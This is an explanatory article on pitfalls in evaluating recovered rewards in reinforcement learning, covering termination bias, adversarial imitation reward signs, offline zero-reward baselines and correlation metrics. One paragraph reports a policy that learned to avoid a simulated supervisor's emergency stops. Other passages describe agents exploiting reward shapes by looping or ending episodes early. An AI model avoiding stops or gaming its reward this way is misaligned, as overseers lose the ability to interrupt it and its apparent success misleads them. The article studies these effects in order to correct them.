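In a task that never ends, a constant reward, like a zero reward, gives every policy the same return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 whatever the agent does. If the episode ends after T steps, the sum is (1 − 0.99ᵀ)/0.01, which depends on T.

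| Episode ends after | Zero reward | +1 per step | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 9.6 | −9.6 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 63.4 | −63.4 |
| 1,000 steps | 0 | 100.0 | −100.0 |
| Never | 0 | 100 | −100 |

An agent that receives +1 per step should stay alive as long as possible, and one that receives −1 should end the episode at once. Researchers often treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. In this view, a reward of +1 until the end isn't constant, because it drops to 0 in the absorbing state. If that state also gave +1 per step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, an episode that ended after 100 steps would earn a further 36.6, and every episode would total 100 regardless of its length.

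Only some stops count as ends in this sense. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a standard library of test environments, distinguishes termination, such as a robot falling over, from truncation, where an outside condition cuts the episode short. The optimiser counts future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should still add the predicted value of the next state, as if the episode had continued.

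Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how much this can matter even when the reward is zero. They fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a simulated supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. With no added reward, training should have left the policy unchanged. But when they treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, because the objective still contained other terms that the policy could collect only while the episode lasted. They recommend treating the stops as truncations.

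Designers usually end episodes for reasons connected to the task. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, so +1 per step rewards the agent for keeping it up. In MountainCar, it ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so −1 per step rewards the agent for getting there quickly. The documentation of *imitation*, a library of reward and imitation learning algorithms, notes that a learner can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. A constant reward also works in some video games. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), +1 per step for staying alive is enough for a high score in Breakout.

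In a task that can end early, a recovered reward can score well just by favouring long or short episodes. A zero-reward baseline doesn't control for this, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The evaluator should therefore also train on constant rewards of +1 and −1 per step, and replace J_zero with the highest of the three returns under the true reward.

### The sign of an adversarial reward

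The shortcut matters most for adversarial imitation, where the formula often fixes the reward's sign in advance. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) rewards the policy according to D, the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. Researchers use several formulas for this reward, all of which increase with D.

| Reward | Possible sign | Value when D = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
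| −log(1 − D) | positive only | +0.69 |
| log D | negative only | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 |

A classifier that has learned nothing outputs 1/2 for every step. The first formula then gives a positive reward at each step, which encourages the agent to survive, while the second gives a negative reward, which encourages it to stop. Only the third gives a reward of zero.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a positive reward can go wrong even with a perfect classifier. Its example has two ordinary states and a goal, where the episode ends. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again, and then to the goal.

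The move from the first state to the second makes up half of each policy's steps, so the best possible classifier gives it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.693. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.099. The expert never moves back, so that step has D = 0 and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

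loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The looping policy receives more reward than the expert it is supposed to imitate. The expert would receive more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 percent of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63 percent.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) generalises the argument. Suppose a classifier gives a reward of R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. An agent could follow the expert until just before the end, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and most researchers set γ close to 1.

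Negative rewards have the opposite fault because they encourage the agent to end the episode. This works when success is the only way to end it, but if falling over or breaking something also ends it, the agent may do that instead. The third formula, which AIRL uses, can cause the same problem. Early in training, the policy is still poor and the classifier easily identifies its behaviour, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues note that agents commonly finish the episode early instead of learning to imitate.

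### What constant rewards can earn

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 1/2, so the agent received +0.69 on every step and the demonstrations played no role. The agent still earned a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning earned from demonstrations. The true reward in Hopper includes one point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so the agent may have learned little more than to stand still.

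Because of this result, other scores on Hopper should be measured from the constant reward's 1,000 rather than from zero. If the expert earns 3,000, an imitation algorithm that earns 1,500 has made only a quarter of the possible gain, even though its score is half the expert's.

Jena and colleagues compared constant rewards with trained classifiers in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end early when the agent fails, by opening the wrong door in GoToDoor, opening the doors in the wrong order in RedBlueDoors, or touching lava in DistShift. The table gives success rates over three seeds with 20 runs each.

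| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), trained | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, trained | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D − log(1 − D), trained | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With positive rewards, a thousand expert demonstrations made almost no difference, and the agents wandered until time ran out. In Empty, the negative constant matched the best trained classifier, so we can't judge the classifier by a perfect score there. In DistShift, the trained negative reward succeeded 85 percent of the time, but the constant alone succeeded 65 percent of the time. If a policy trained on the true reward always succeeds, the normalised score is (85 − 65)/(100 − 65), or 57 percent. RedBlueDoors is a much better test because the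 constant never succeeded there.

The two-signed reward did best or tied for best in all five worlds, and Jena and colleagues recommend it as a "neutral" reward. But the ranking is very different in robot locomotion. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight formulas in six tasks, again with GAIL. Its results for the three formulas above follow, on a scale where 1 is about expert level.

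| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls or gets into a bad position. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, it runs for a fixed number of steps. The choice of formula mattered only where episodes could end early, which is strong evidence that the difference came from the reward's sign. The failure of the neutral reward also fits the warning about early training, when its rewards are still mostly negative and a robot loses the least by falling over immediately.

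Too large a survival bonus may hurt even when survival is the right aim. Wang and Li also tried a reward of e^D, which is always between 1 and 2.7, so even an obviously wrong step earns at least 1. This reward reached only 0.56 in Hopper and 0.24 in Walker, whereas a reward of plain D, which can fall to 0, reached expert level in both.

Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, removed the demonstrations from the classifier's training, leaving a network that gave the same negative reward for every image. In several grid worlds and simple 3D mazes, agents trained with this network quickly learned the task, while agents trained with the full method and its demonstrations failed. The agents trained without demonstrations did not learn in a world with lava, where a quick ending could be good or bad. Dsouza also tried several fixed constants, as Kostrikov and colleagues had done,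 but could not get them to work. The network's output changed during training, which may partly explain its success, so one failed run with a constant reward does not prove that a task is free of the shortcut.

### Repairing the reward

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to the value of zero that algorithms assign to the future after an episode ends. Their remedy is to learn that value too. They add the absorbing state to both the expert's and the policy's data, marked by an extra input, and let the classifier assign it a reward like any other state. If that reward is r_a, the final step of an episode is worth

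r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a / (1 − γ)

Suppose the classifier is untrained and gives +0.69 everywhere, including the absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, ending the episode now adds 0.99 × 0.69/0.01, or about 69. The agent would have earned the same by surviving forever, so the constant again gives it no reason to prefer either. Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed formula unstable in practice and instead had the optimiser build up the value step by step.

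The test of the remedy used a simulated robot arm that has to reach a block as quickly as possible. With a positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the correction, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The method's weakness is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the agent gets the same large reward for a good ending as for a bad one. Jena and colleagues reimplemented the method with a different optimiser and found that it succeeded in all runs in Empty but in only 26 percent of runs in GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode.

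Researchers are still working around this bias. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model with a reward derived from demonstrations. They warn that an agent with positive rewards may stay alive to collect more and never complete the task. An earlier version of their algorithm already addressed this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which makes them all negative. This is sensible when success is the only way an episode can end early, but it means the researchers set the correct sign by hand instead of learning it from the demonstrations.

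Their experiments compare the learned reward with a reward of −1 per step. The runs shared a starting policy and initial data, and differed only in the reward and in how strongly training held the policy to the demonstrations. Each run was scored by how much success it lost over 500,000 steps, from 0 for a policy that always succeeded to 5 for one that never did. In a coffee-making task, the median loss was 0.24 with the learned reward and 3.12 with −1 per step, so the learned reward contributed far more than its sign alone.

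But −1 per step until success is also the true reward in that task, so the recovered reward beats the true one here because it is easier to learn from. The pretrained model lost only 1.10 without any fine-tuning, so training on the true reward did harm for much of the run. If a zero reward left that model unchanged, J_true would be below J_zero, and the normalised score would have a negative denominator. The score is meaningful only if the evaluator first finds an optimiser that can learn from the true reward.

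### A test for the bias itself

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks designed to detect this bias directly. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two states, and from the second it can also move to a third state, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 10 steps. The reward is +1 everywhere in EarlyTerm+ and −1 everywhere in EarlyTerm−, so the expert keeps going in EarlyTerm+ and ends the episode after two moves in EarlyTerm−. The learner only has to recover the sign of the reward, which is obvious from the demonstrations.

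Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each, and scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Two implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third showed the reverse. Someone who compared the three on Hopper alone could easily mistake a difference in the sign of their rewards for a difference in quality.

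A preference-based learner's performance ranged from random to expert level depending on the seed. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information. The learner therefore kept whatever reward its network had at the start, which sometimes happened to have the right sign. Testing only one lucky seed would have made the learner look successful. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes including in the comparisons segments that end early, which would give such a learner informative comparisons.

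### Giving every episode the same length

A more thorough fix is to change the environment so that every episode is the same length. If the robot falls, the simulation continues with the robot on the ground. A constant reward then adds up to the same total for every policy, so the agent has to learn from the data that lying on the ground is bad.

The *imitation* documentation argues that correcting the reward is not enough, because the way an episode ends still reveals information about the reward, and Kostrikov and colleagues' method only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally well. By default, the library does not allow GAIL, AIRL or preference-based learners to train on episodes of varying length. A companion project, seals, offers versions of common benchmarks without informative endings, along with the DERAIL tasks.

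Researchers in preference learning had already taken this precaution. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that episode endings revealed information about the task even when the agent couldn't see the reward, so they replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a similar setup, in which the agent sees one continuous game and receives no signal when it loses a life.

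Making every episode the same length can change which policies are optimal. If the true reward is +1 per step until the robot falls, and the new version keeps giving +1 afterwards, falling no longer reduces the total reward. The designer has to set the reward to 0 after a fall. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* advises researchers to explain any such effect on the optimal policies. Dsouza notes that in tasks with a goal, nobody has defined what the agent should do for the rest of the episode after reaching it. Training may also take longer, because the agent spends more time in situations where its actions no longer matter.

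An engineer who wants a working robot has no reason to ignore the information in how an episode ends. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, adds a constant positive reward per step to discourage falls. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals without a reward function, by predicting which states they will visit later. A failure cuts off those later states, and an algorithm that ignores this overestimates the value of risky actions. Correcting for it made agents survive longer and reach more goals, using only one bit that records whether an episode ended in failure.

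The *imitation* documentation makes a similar allowance for evaluators when the ending is trivial and the task is hard, as with a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. It says they should disclose that the ending reveals information. They could also measure how much it reveals by training the robot on a reward of +1 per step and reporting how often it solves the cube.

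## The zero-reward baseline on fixed datasets

In most of the experiments so far, a new policy could interact with its environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to find a good policy using only a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This is useful where trial and error is dangerous or expensive.

To test a recovered reward offline, the evaluator replaces the original reward on every recorded transition with the recovered one, trains a policy on the relabelled dataset, and measures that policy's true return in the simulator. The zero-reward baseline uses the same procedure with every reward set to 0. On many popular datasets, the policy trained on zero rewards does about as well as one trained on the true reward, even where no episode can end early.

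### Why a zero reward still produces a good policy

Offline learning is difficult mainly because the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the data. Some of these estimates are too high, and a policy that maximizes estimated value will pick the overestimated actions. An online agent would try them, get less reward than expected and correct the estimates, but an offline agent can't. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and others lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Both methods pull the policy towards the dataset, even when the reward is zero.

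Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a simple offline algorithm, shows this exactly. For each recorded action, AWR computes the return G that followed it in the data, and it trains a network V(s) to predict the return from each state. It then chooses the policy that maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) × exp((G − V(s)) / τ)

The logarithm grows as the policy gives the recorded action a higher probability. The exponential is a weight, which is larger for actions that turned out better than expected, and τ sets how much larger. If every reward is zero, every G is 0, so V(s) is 0 as well, and every weight is exp(0) = 1. Only the average of log π(a | s) remains, and maximising that is behavioural cloning. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives this derivation. With a zero reward, AWR therefore copies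 whoever produced the data, and if that was an expert, the copy should be close to expert level.

A constant reward has the same effect if all recorded episodes are equally long. If their lengths differ, the weights favour long or short episodes, which is the termination bias again.

### How little the reward matters in D4RL

Shin and colleagues measured the effect on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. Its robot datasets are named after the policies that produced the data: a random policy ("random"), a half-trained one ("medium"), every policy leading up to the half-trained one ("medium-replay"), an expert, or a mixture of medium and expert. They trained policies on the true reward, on zero reward, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average true reward. These are some of their results for AWR, averaged over three seeds.

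| Dataset | True reward | Average | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

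In halfcheetah-medium, the policy trained with zero reward lost only 5 percent of the return. In hopper-medium, training with a constant reward worked better than training with the true reward. The maze dataset records a ball rolling to one random goal after another, but the task is to reach one particular place. Nothing makes a policy that copies this behaviour stop there, and the policy trained with zero reward did worse than moving at random.

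The fifth column, which Shin and colleagues label only "random", gives the score of a random policy rather than a policy trained on random rewards. The score is the same for all datasets of a given robot and under all four algorithms they tested, which would be very unlikely if training had produced it. Their appendix also refers to a purely random policy.

The last column is their degradation percentage. It treats the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy as three baselines and computes

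(J_true − J_best baseline) / (J_true − J_worst baseline)

or zero if the best baseline matches the true reward. For halfcheetah-medium, that is (4096.0 − 3984.4) / (4096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5 percent. They kept the tasks that reached 20 percent, to leave a learned reward enough room to improve on the baselines. Of 17 tasks, five passed: the two mazes, a traffic simulation (flow-merge), halfcheetah-random, and kitchen-complete, where a robot arm handles kitchen objects.

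The result depends heavily on the worst baseline. Halfcheetah-random scores 19.98 percent, so it passes only by rounding. Without the random policy in the formula, it would score 98 percent, because training with either trivial reward loses nearly all of the gain from the true reward. But halfcheetah-medium would then score 56 percent, although a zero reward lowers its return very little. Looking at the returns themselves is safer. Kitchen-complete is the most doubtful of the five, since its scores with the true reward and with zero both round to 0.3, and its percentage falls below 20 under the other three algorithms.

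Those three algorithms would also have led to a different selection. This is partly because Shin and colleagues used a different formula for them, which divides the drop in score by the size of the true-reward score. When that score is near zero, the percentage becomes very large. For example, a drop from −0.6 to −1.5 on halfcheetah-random counts as 134 percent. But the algorithms' returns also differ. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR earned 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with zero, so the reward barely mattered. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, earned 5,603 with the true reward and −512 with zero. A dataset that tests rewards well with one optimiser can therefore be useless with another.

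Zero degradation can also mean that the optimiser failed. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often reach expert performance on expert data. Results from the BEAR algorithm on halfcheetah-expert support this, with a return of 11,329 when trained on the true reward and 10,628 when trained on zero reward. AWR's degradation on the same data is 0 percent because it learned almost nothing from either reward, with returns of only 468 from the true reward and 493 from zero.

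### Staying inside the data

Some policies trained on wrong rewards do much better than the behavior in the data, which copying cannot explain. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many such cases and traced them to pessimism in the algorithm and a bias in how people collect data.

Li and colleagues' first example is a small grid with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. The dataset contains many poor runs. Recording stopped early if a run touched lava and otherwise continued to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Li and colleagues replaced the true reward with zeros, with random numbers, and with its negative, which made lava worth +1 and the key −1. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same key-reaching policy from all three, while behavioural cloning failed.

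The algorithm assigns a worst-case value to whatever comes after a recording stops, so it avoids actions that lead to early stops. Cloning copies an action if it is common in the data, even when it leads to lava a few steps later. Staying inside the data for a whole episode requires planning, and Li and colleagues call the algorithm's tendency to stay there a survival instinct.

Their theorem generalizes the argument. Let r be the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the data never cover action a in state s and 0 otherwise.

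The data reveal nothing about rewards outside their coverage. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm therefore has to find a policy with low regret under *every* reward that equals r on the data, however low it is elsewhere. One of these is r − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do terribly under this reward, while one that stayed inside would pay no penalty. Low regret under r − λc therefore means that the learned policy rarely leaves. In effect the algorithm solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint down:

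maximise the return under r, subject to never leaving the data

With a zero reward, all policies that satisfy the constraint tie, so the true return depends on how good those policies are. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a positive bias of 1/ε if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any r in a chosen class of rewards, has a true return within ε of the optimum. Combining the two steps gives

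J(optimal policy) − J(learned policy) ≤ ε + a remainder

where the remainder shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The theorem assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy does, and it ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside.

The options A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, show what ε measures. If the dataset contains only A, a pessimistic learner picks A whatever reward it is given, so ε is 0. If it contains A and B, a wrong reward can lead the learner to B, so ε is 4. If it contains all three, a wrong reward can lead the learner to C, so ε is 10 and the dataset gives no protection against a wrong reward.

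Li and colleagues prove that two common kinds of data have a positive bias for any reward. The first is data from an optimal policy, since an agent can only stay within that data by behaving optimally. The second is data with a length bias, where longer recordings also tend to be better. This happens when someone stops bad runs early, for example to protect a robot, so it can arise even when the people or policies that produced the data are far from expert.

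### Training on the wrong reward

Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 policies on 15 D4RL datasets, 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and a set of safety tasks. For the first two groups, they used five algorithms and the same three wrong rewards. (They say Shin and colleagues had already tested random rewards, but that column gave the random policy's scores.) The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the most pessimistic of the five algorithms, averaged over ten seeds. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

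| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random rewards | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In hopper-medium, ATAC did better when it was rewarded for falling over and going backwards than when it was rewarded for hopping forward. Recordings of the hopper end when it falls, so the longest are also the best, and staying inside the data means continuing to hop. In walker2d-expert, almost all the data is expert behaviour. The replay dataset contains many different policies, so there are many ways to stay inside the data, and the true reward helped a lot. Halfcheetah episodes are all equally long,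 so there is no length bias. In halfcheetah-medium-expert, both mediocre and expert running stay inside the data, and without the true reward ATAC ended up close to the mediocre level.

In the hopper and walker tasks, D4RL marks a fall as the end of an episode, and a pessimistic algorithm could treat lying on the ground as a safe state covered by the data. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the recorded falls before training on wrong rewards. This edit gives the algorithm information about the task, because it puts falling outside the data. It does not explain away the hopper-medium result, since ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward on the edited data, no better than with the wrong rewards.

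For other algorithms, removing the falls from the data changes the conclusion. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward on the original data and 2.0 with a zero reward on the edited data. With the true reward on the edited data, it scored 2.1. The missing falls ruined the training, so comparing the first two scores can't show whether the reward matters. An evaluator who changes anything besides the reward also needs a run with the true reward and the same changes.

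Li and colleagues also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, and chose the setting with the best true score. This treats all the rewards alike, but someone without the true reward could not have tuned this way. The wrong-reward scores are therefore somewhat optimistic estimates of what an algorithm achieves without any information about the reward.

In Meta-World, the recordings came from a scripted policy, mostly with heavy noise added to its actions. On the task of inserting a peg from the side, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward, 88 percent with zeros and 92 percent with the negated reward, while cloning succeeded 58 percent of the time. The true reward did help on the hand-insert task, where ATAC succeeded 80 percent of the time with it and 36 percent with zeros. Here too, the way recordings ended played a part. Li and colleagues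 had changed the environment so that success ended the episode, while failed runs timed out. An offline algorithm treats the successful ending as a state where it can stay forever. They point out that the original version, where every run lasts 500 steps, would not in general have this bias.

### A score for data bias

Li and colleagues propose that anyone testing an offline algorithm should also train it on wrong rewards, to separate what it gains by maximising return from what the data provide anyway. They turn the results into an estimate of the data's bias:

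J* / (J* − the lowest of J_zero, J_random and J_negated)

J* is an estimate of the optimal return, and the score is infinite if the worst of the three runs reaches it. If the dataset for the three options contains only A, the score is infinite. With A and B it is 10/4, or 2.5, and with all three options it is 10/10, or 1. With J* set to 100, ATAC's results give scores of 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium.

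A dataset with a low bias score can still be a poor test of recovered rewards, because the score depends on the worst wrong reward, whereas a recovered reward has to beat the best trivial one. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward, 81.2 with a reward of zero and 42.4 with the negated reward. The bias score is again only 1.7, yet the zero reward did better than the true one. Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage compares the true reward with the best baseline, so it would be zero here and would rule the dataset out.

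The negated reward isn't trivial either, since it contains all the information in the true reward with the sign reversed. It is useful for checking whether an algorithm responds to rewards at all. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from recorded sequences instead of maximising a return, scored 43.0 on halfcheetah-medium with all four rewards, so it can't be used to judge a recovered reward.

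### A very simple reward

If much of a policy's performance comes from the dataset, a crude reward may be enough to produce the rest. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested how crude the reward can be. Several recent methods take one good demonstration and use an optimisation technique called optimal transport to reward each recorded state according to how well its trajectory matches the demonstration. Dong and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward, the negative distance from the state to the nearest state in the demonstration, regardless of when in the episode either state occurs.

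They did not train on a zero reward, but they report scores for behavioural cloning, which are a fair substitute for the zero-reward baseline with one of their algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL fits its policy by weighted cloning, much as AWR does. In Li and colleagues' runs on hopper-medium, IQL with a zero reward scored 53.1 and cloning scored 53.3. The table gives total scores with IQL over each group of datasets.

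| Datasets | Cloning | Nearest state | Optimal transport | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 running and hopping | 454 | 679 | 662 | 709 |
| 6 ant mazes | 103 | 404 | 385 | 390 |
| 8 robot hand | 129 | 129 | 137 | 148 |

The simple reward did about as well as optimal transport. In the first two groups, it achieved most or all of the true reward's improvement over cloning. With the robot hand, it did not improve on cloning at all, which would be easy to miss if you saw only that it reached 87 percent of the true reward's score.

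Success on a fixed dataset did not carry over to learning by trial and error. In nine Meta-World tasks, where the policy had to collect its own experience, the nearest-state reward led to no successes, while a variant that compares each step with the same stage of the demonstration succeeded 46 percent of the time on average. Dong and colleagues explain that the nearest-state reward is high wherever the agent is close to any demonstrated state, including the starting state, so the agent gains little reward by making progress. A pessimistic algorithm trained on recordings of competent behaviour can make progress without much guidance from the reward. The tasks and the learning algorithm also differed between the two settings, so the comparison is not clean, but it is a good reason not to treat an offline result as evidence that a reward could train a policy from scratch.

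### Choosing datasets on which the reward matters

Shin and colleagues recommend testing rewards on data that are highly varied or come from many different tasks. According to Li and colleagues' theory, this works because a policy can stay within varied data in more ways, and the reward determines which of them it learns. Practitioners who doubt their reward may instead want narrow data from competent operators, which will protect them from its errors. That protection also makes the data useless to an evaluator who wants to find those errors.

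The difference shows in how well the datasets separate good rewards from bad ones. Shin and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between recorded segments and tried five ways of choosing which segments to compare. They put the results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Converting their trivial-reward results to the same scale gives this comparison.

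| Dataset | Zero | Average | Five learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 95 | 97 | 94 to 103 |
| hopper-medium | 83 | 104 | 89 to 94 |
| maze2d-umaze | 10 | 13 | 61 to 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | −16 | 44 to 86 |

On halfcheetah-medium, one learned reward reached a high score of 94 but still did slightly worse than no reward. On hopper-medium, all five learned rewards did worse than a constant reward. In the mazes, every learned reward clearly beat both trivial rewards, and the differences among the five are large enough to be worth studying, although three seeds are few.

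Even when the data is varied, the optimiser must be able to learn from the true reward. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. CQL scored 30.7 on the same data with the true reward and 1.0 with all-zero rewards, so a test using CQL could have distinguished a good reward from an all-zero one.

Evaluators can also keep a dataset and change the task. Shin and colleagues took recordings of a ball moving between random points in an open space and used a person's comparisons to teach it to circle counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a complete circle. They also recorded 1,000 random runs of a version of CartPole in which every run lasts 200 steps. In these recordings, the pole was balanced for 23 steps on average, swung clockwise for 71 and swung counter-clockwise for 72. Policies trained for these tasks on rewards learned from comparisons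 reached 111, 128 and 190 steps respectively. A policy that copied the data would stay near the original figures. Since the two swinging tasks share a dataset but require opposite behaviour, no single trivial reward could do well on both.

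## Correlating the recovered reward with the true one

Every test so far has evaluated a reward through a policy trained on it, so the result also depended on the optimiser, the data and how episodes ended. In a benchmark, the evaluator can leave the policy out by computing the true and recovered rewards for a sample of transitions and measuring how well the two sets of values agree.

The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon already reported correlations in 2019, for an extension of AIRL to several interacting agents.

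### Three coefficients

Let xᵢ be the true reward for the i-th item in the sample and yᵢ the recovered reward, with means x̄ and ȳ. Pearson's coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

If we plot the recovered rewards against the true ones, their Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. The correlation doesn't change if we add a constant to every recovered reward or multiply them all by a positive number.

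Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall's coefficient counts the pairs of items that the two rewards put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Neither coefficient changes under a transformation that preserves the order of the rewards.

For options A, B and C, the true rewards of 10, 6 and 0 differ from their mean by 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33. The near miss's rewards differ from their own mean by 1.93, 2.03 and −3.97. Pearson's coefficient is therefore 31.5/√(50.7 × 23.6), or 0.91.

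| Recovered reward | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Near miss | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Zero | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The rank coefficients are the same for the swapped reward and the near miss, because each reward reverses one pair out of three. Pearson's coefficient is higher for the near miss, whose error is a tenth of a point, although only the near miss leads to the wrong choice when all three options are available.

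The zero reward never deviates from its mean, so the correlation formula divides zero by zero. Reporting a correlation of 0 would be wrong, because that means the recovered reward varies but has no linear relation to the true one. The evaluator should write "undefined" and explain that the recovered reward was constant. This matters most when averaging over seeds. If two of five runs have a correlation of 0.9 and the other three recover a constant reward, software that skips undefined values will report an average of 0.9, so the evaluator should report the number of undefined runs next to the average.

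A reward of random numbers can correlate highly with the true reward in a small sample. If the three recovered rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, their correlation with the true rewards is at least as high as the near miss's 0.91 about 13 percent of the time. Such high correlations are rarely due to chance in larger samples. But successive steps of an episode resemble each other, so ten thousand steps from ten episodes provide less evidence than ten thousand independent steps would.

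Some differences that these coefficients ignore do affect behaviour. Adding the same number to every reward leaves Pearson's coefficient at 1, even though it can change the best policy in a task that can end early. A correlation over single steps therefore cannot detect the sign errors that determined the results of so many of the adversarial imitation experiments.

Rank coefficients miss more differences because they depend only on the order of the rewards. Suppose one route gives rewards of 10 and then 0, while another gives 6 twice. Without discounting, the second route is better, by 12 to 10. Squaring every reward keeps the individual rewards in order, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients stay at 1, but the first route is now better, by 100 to 72.

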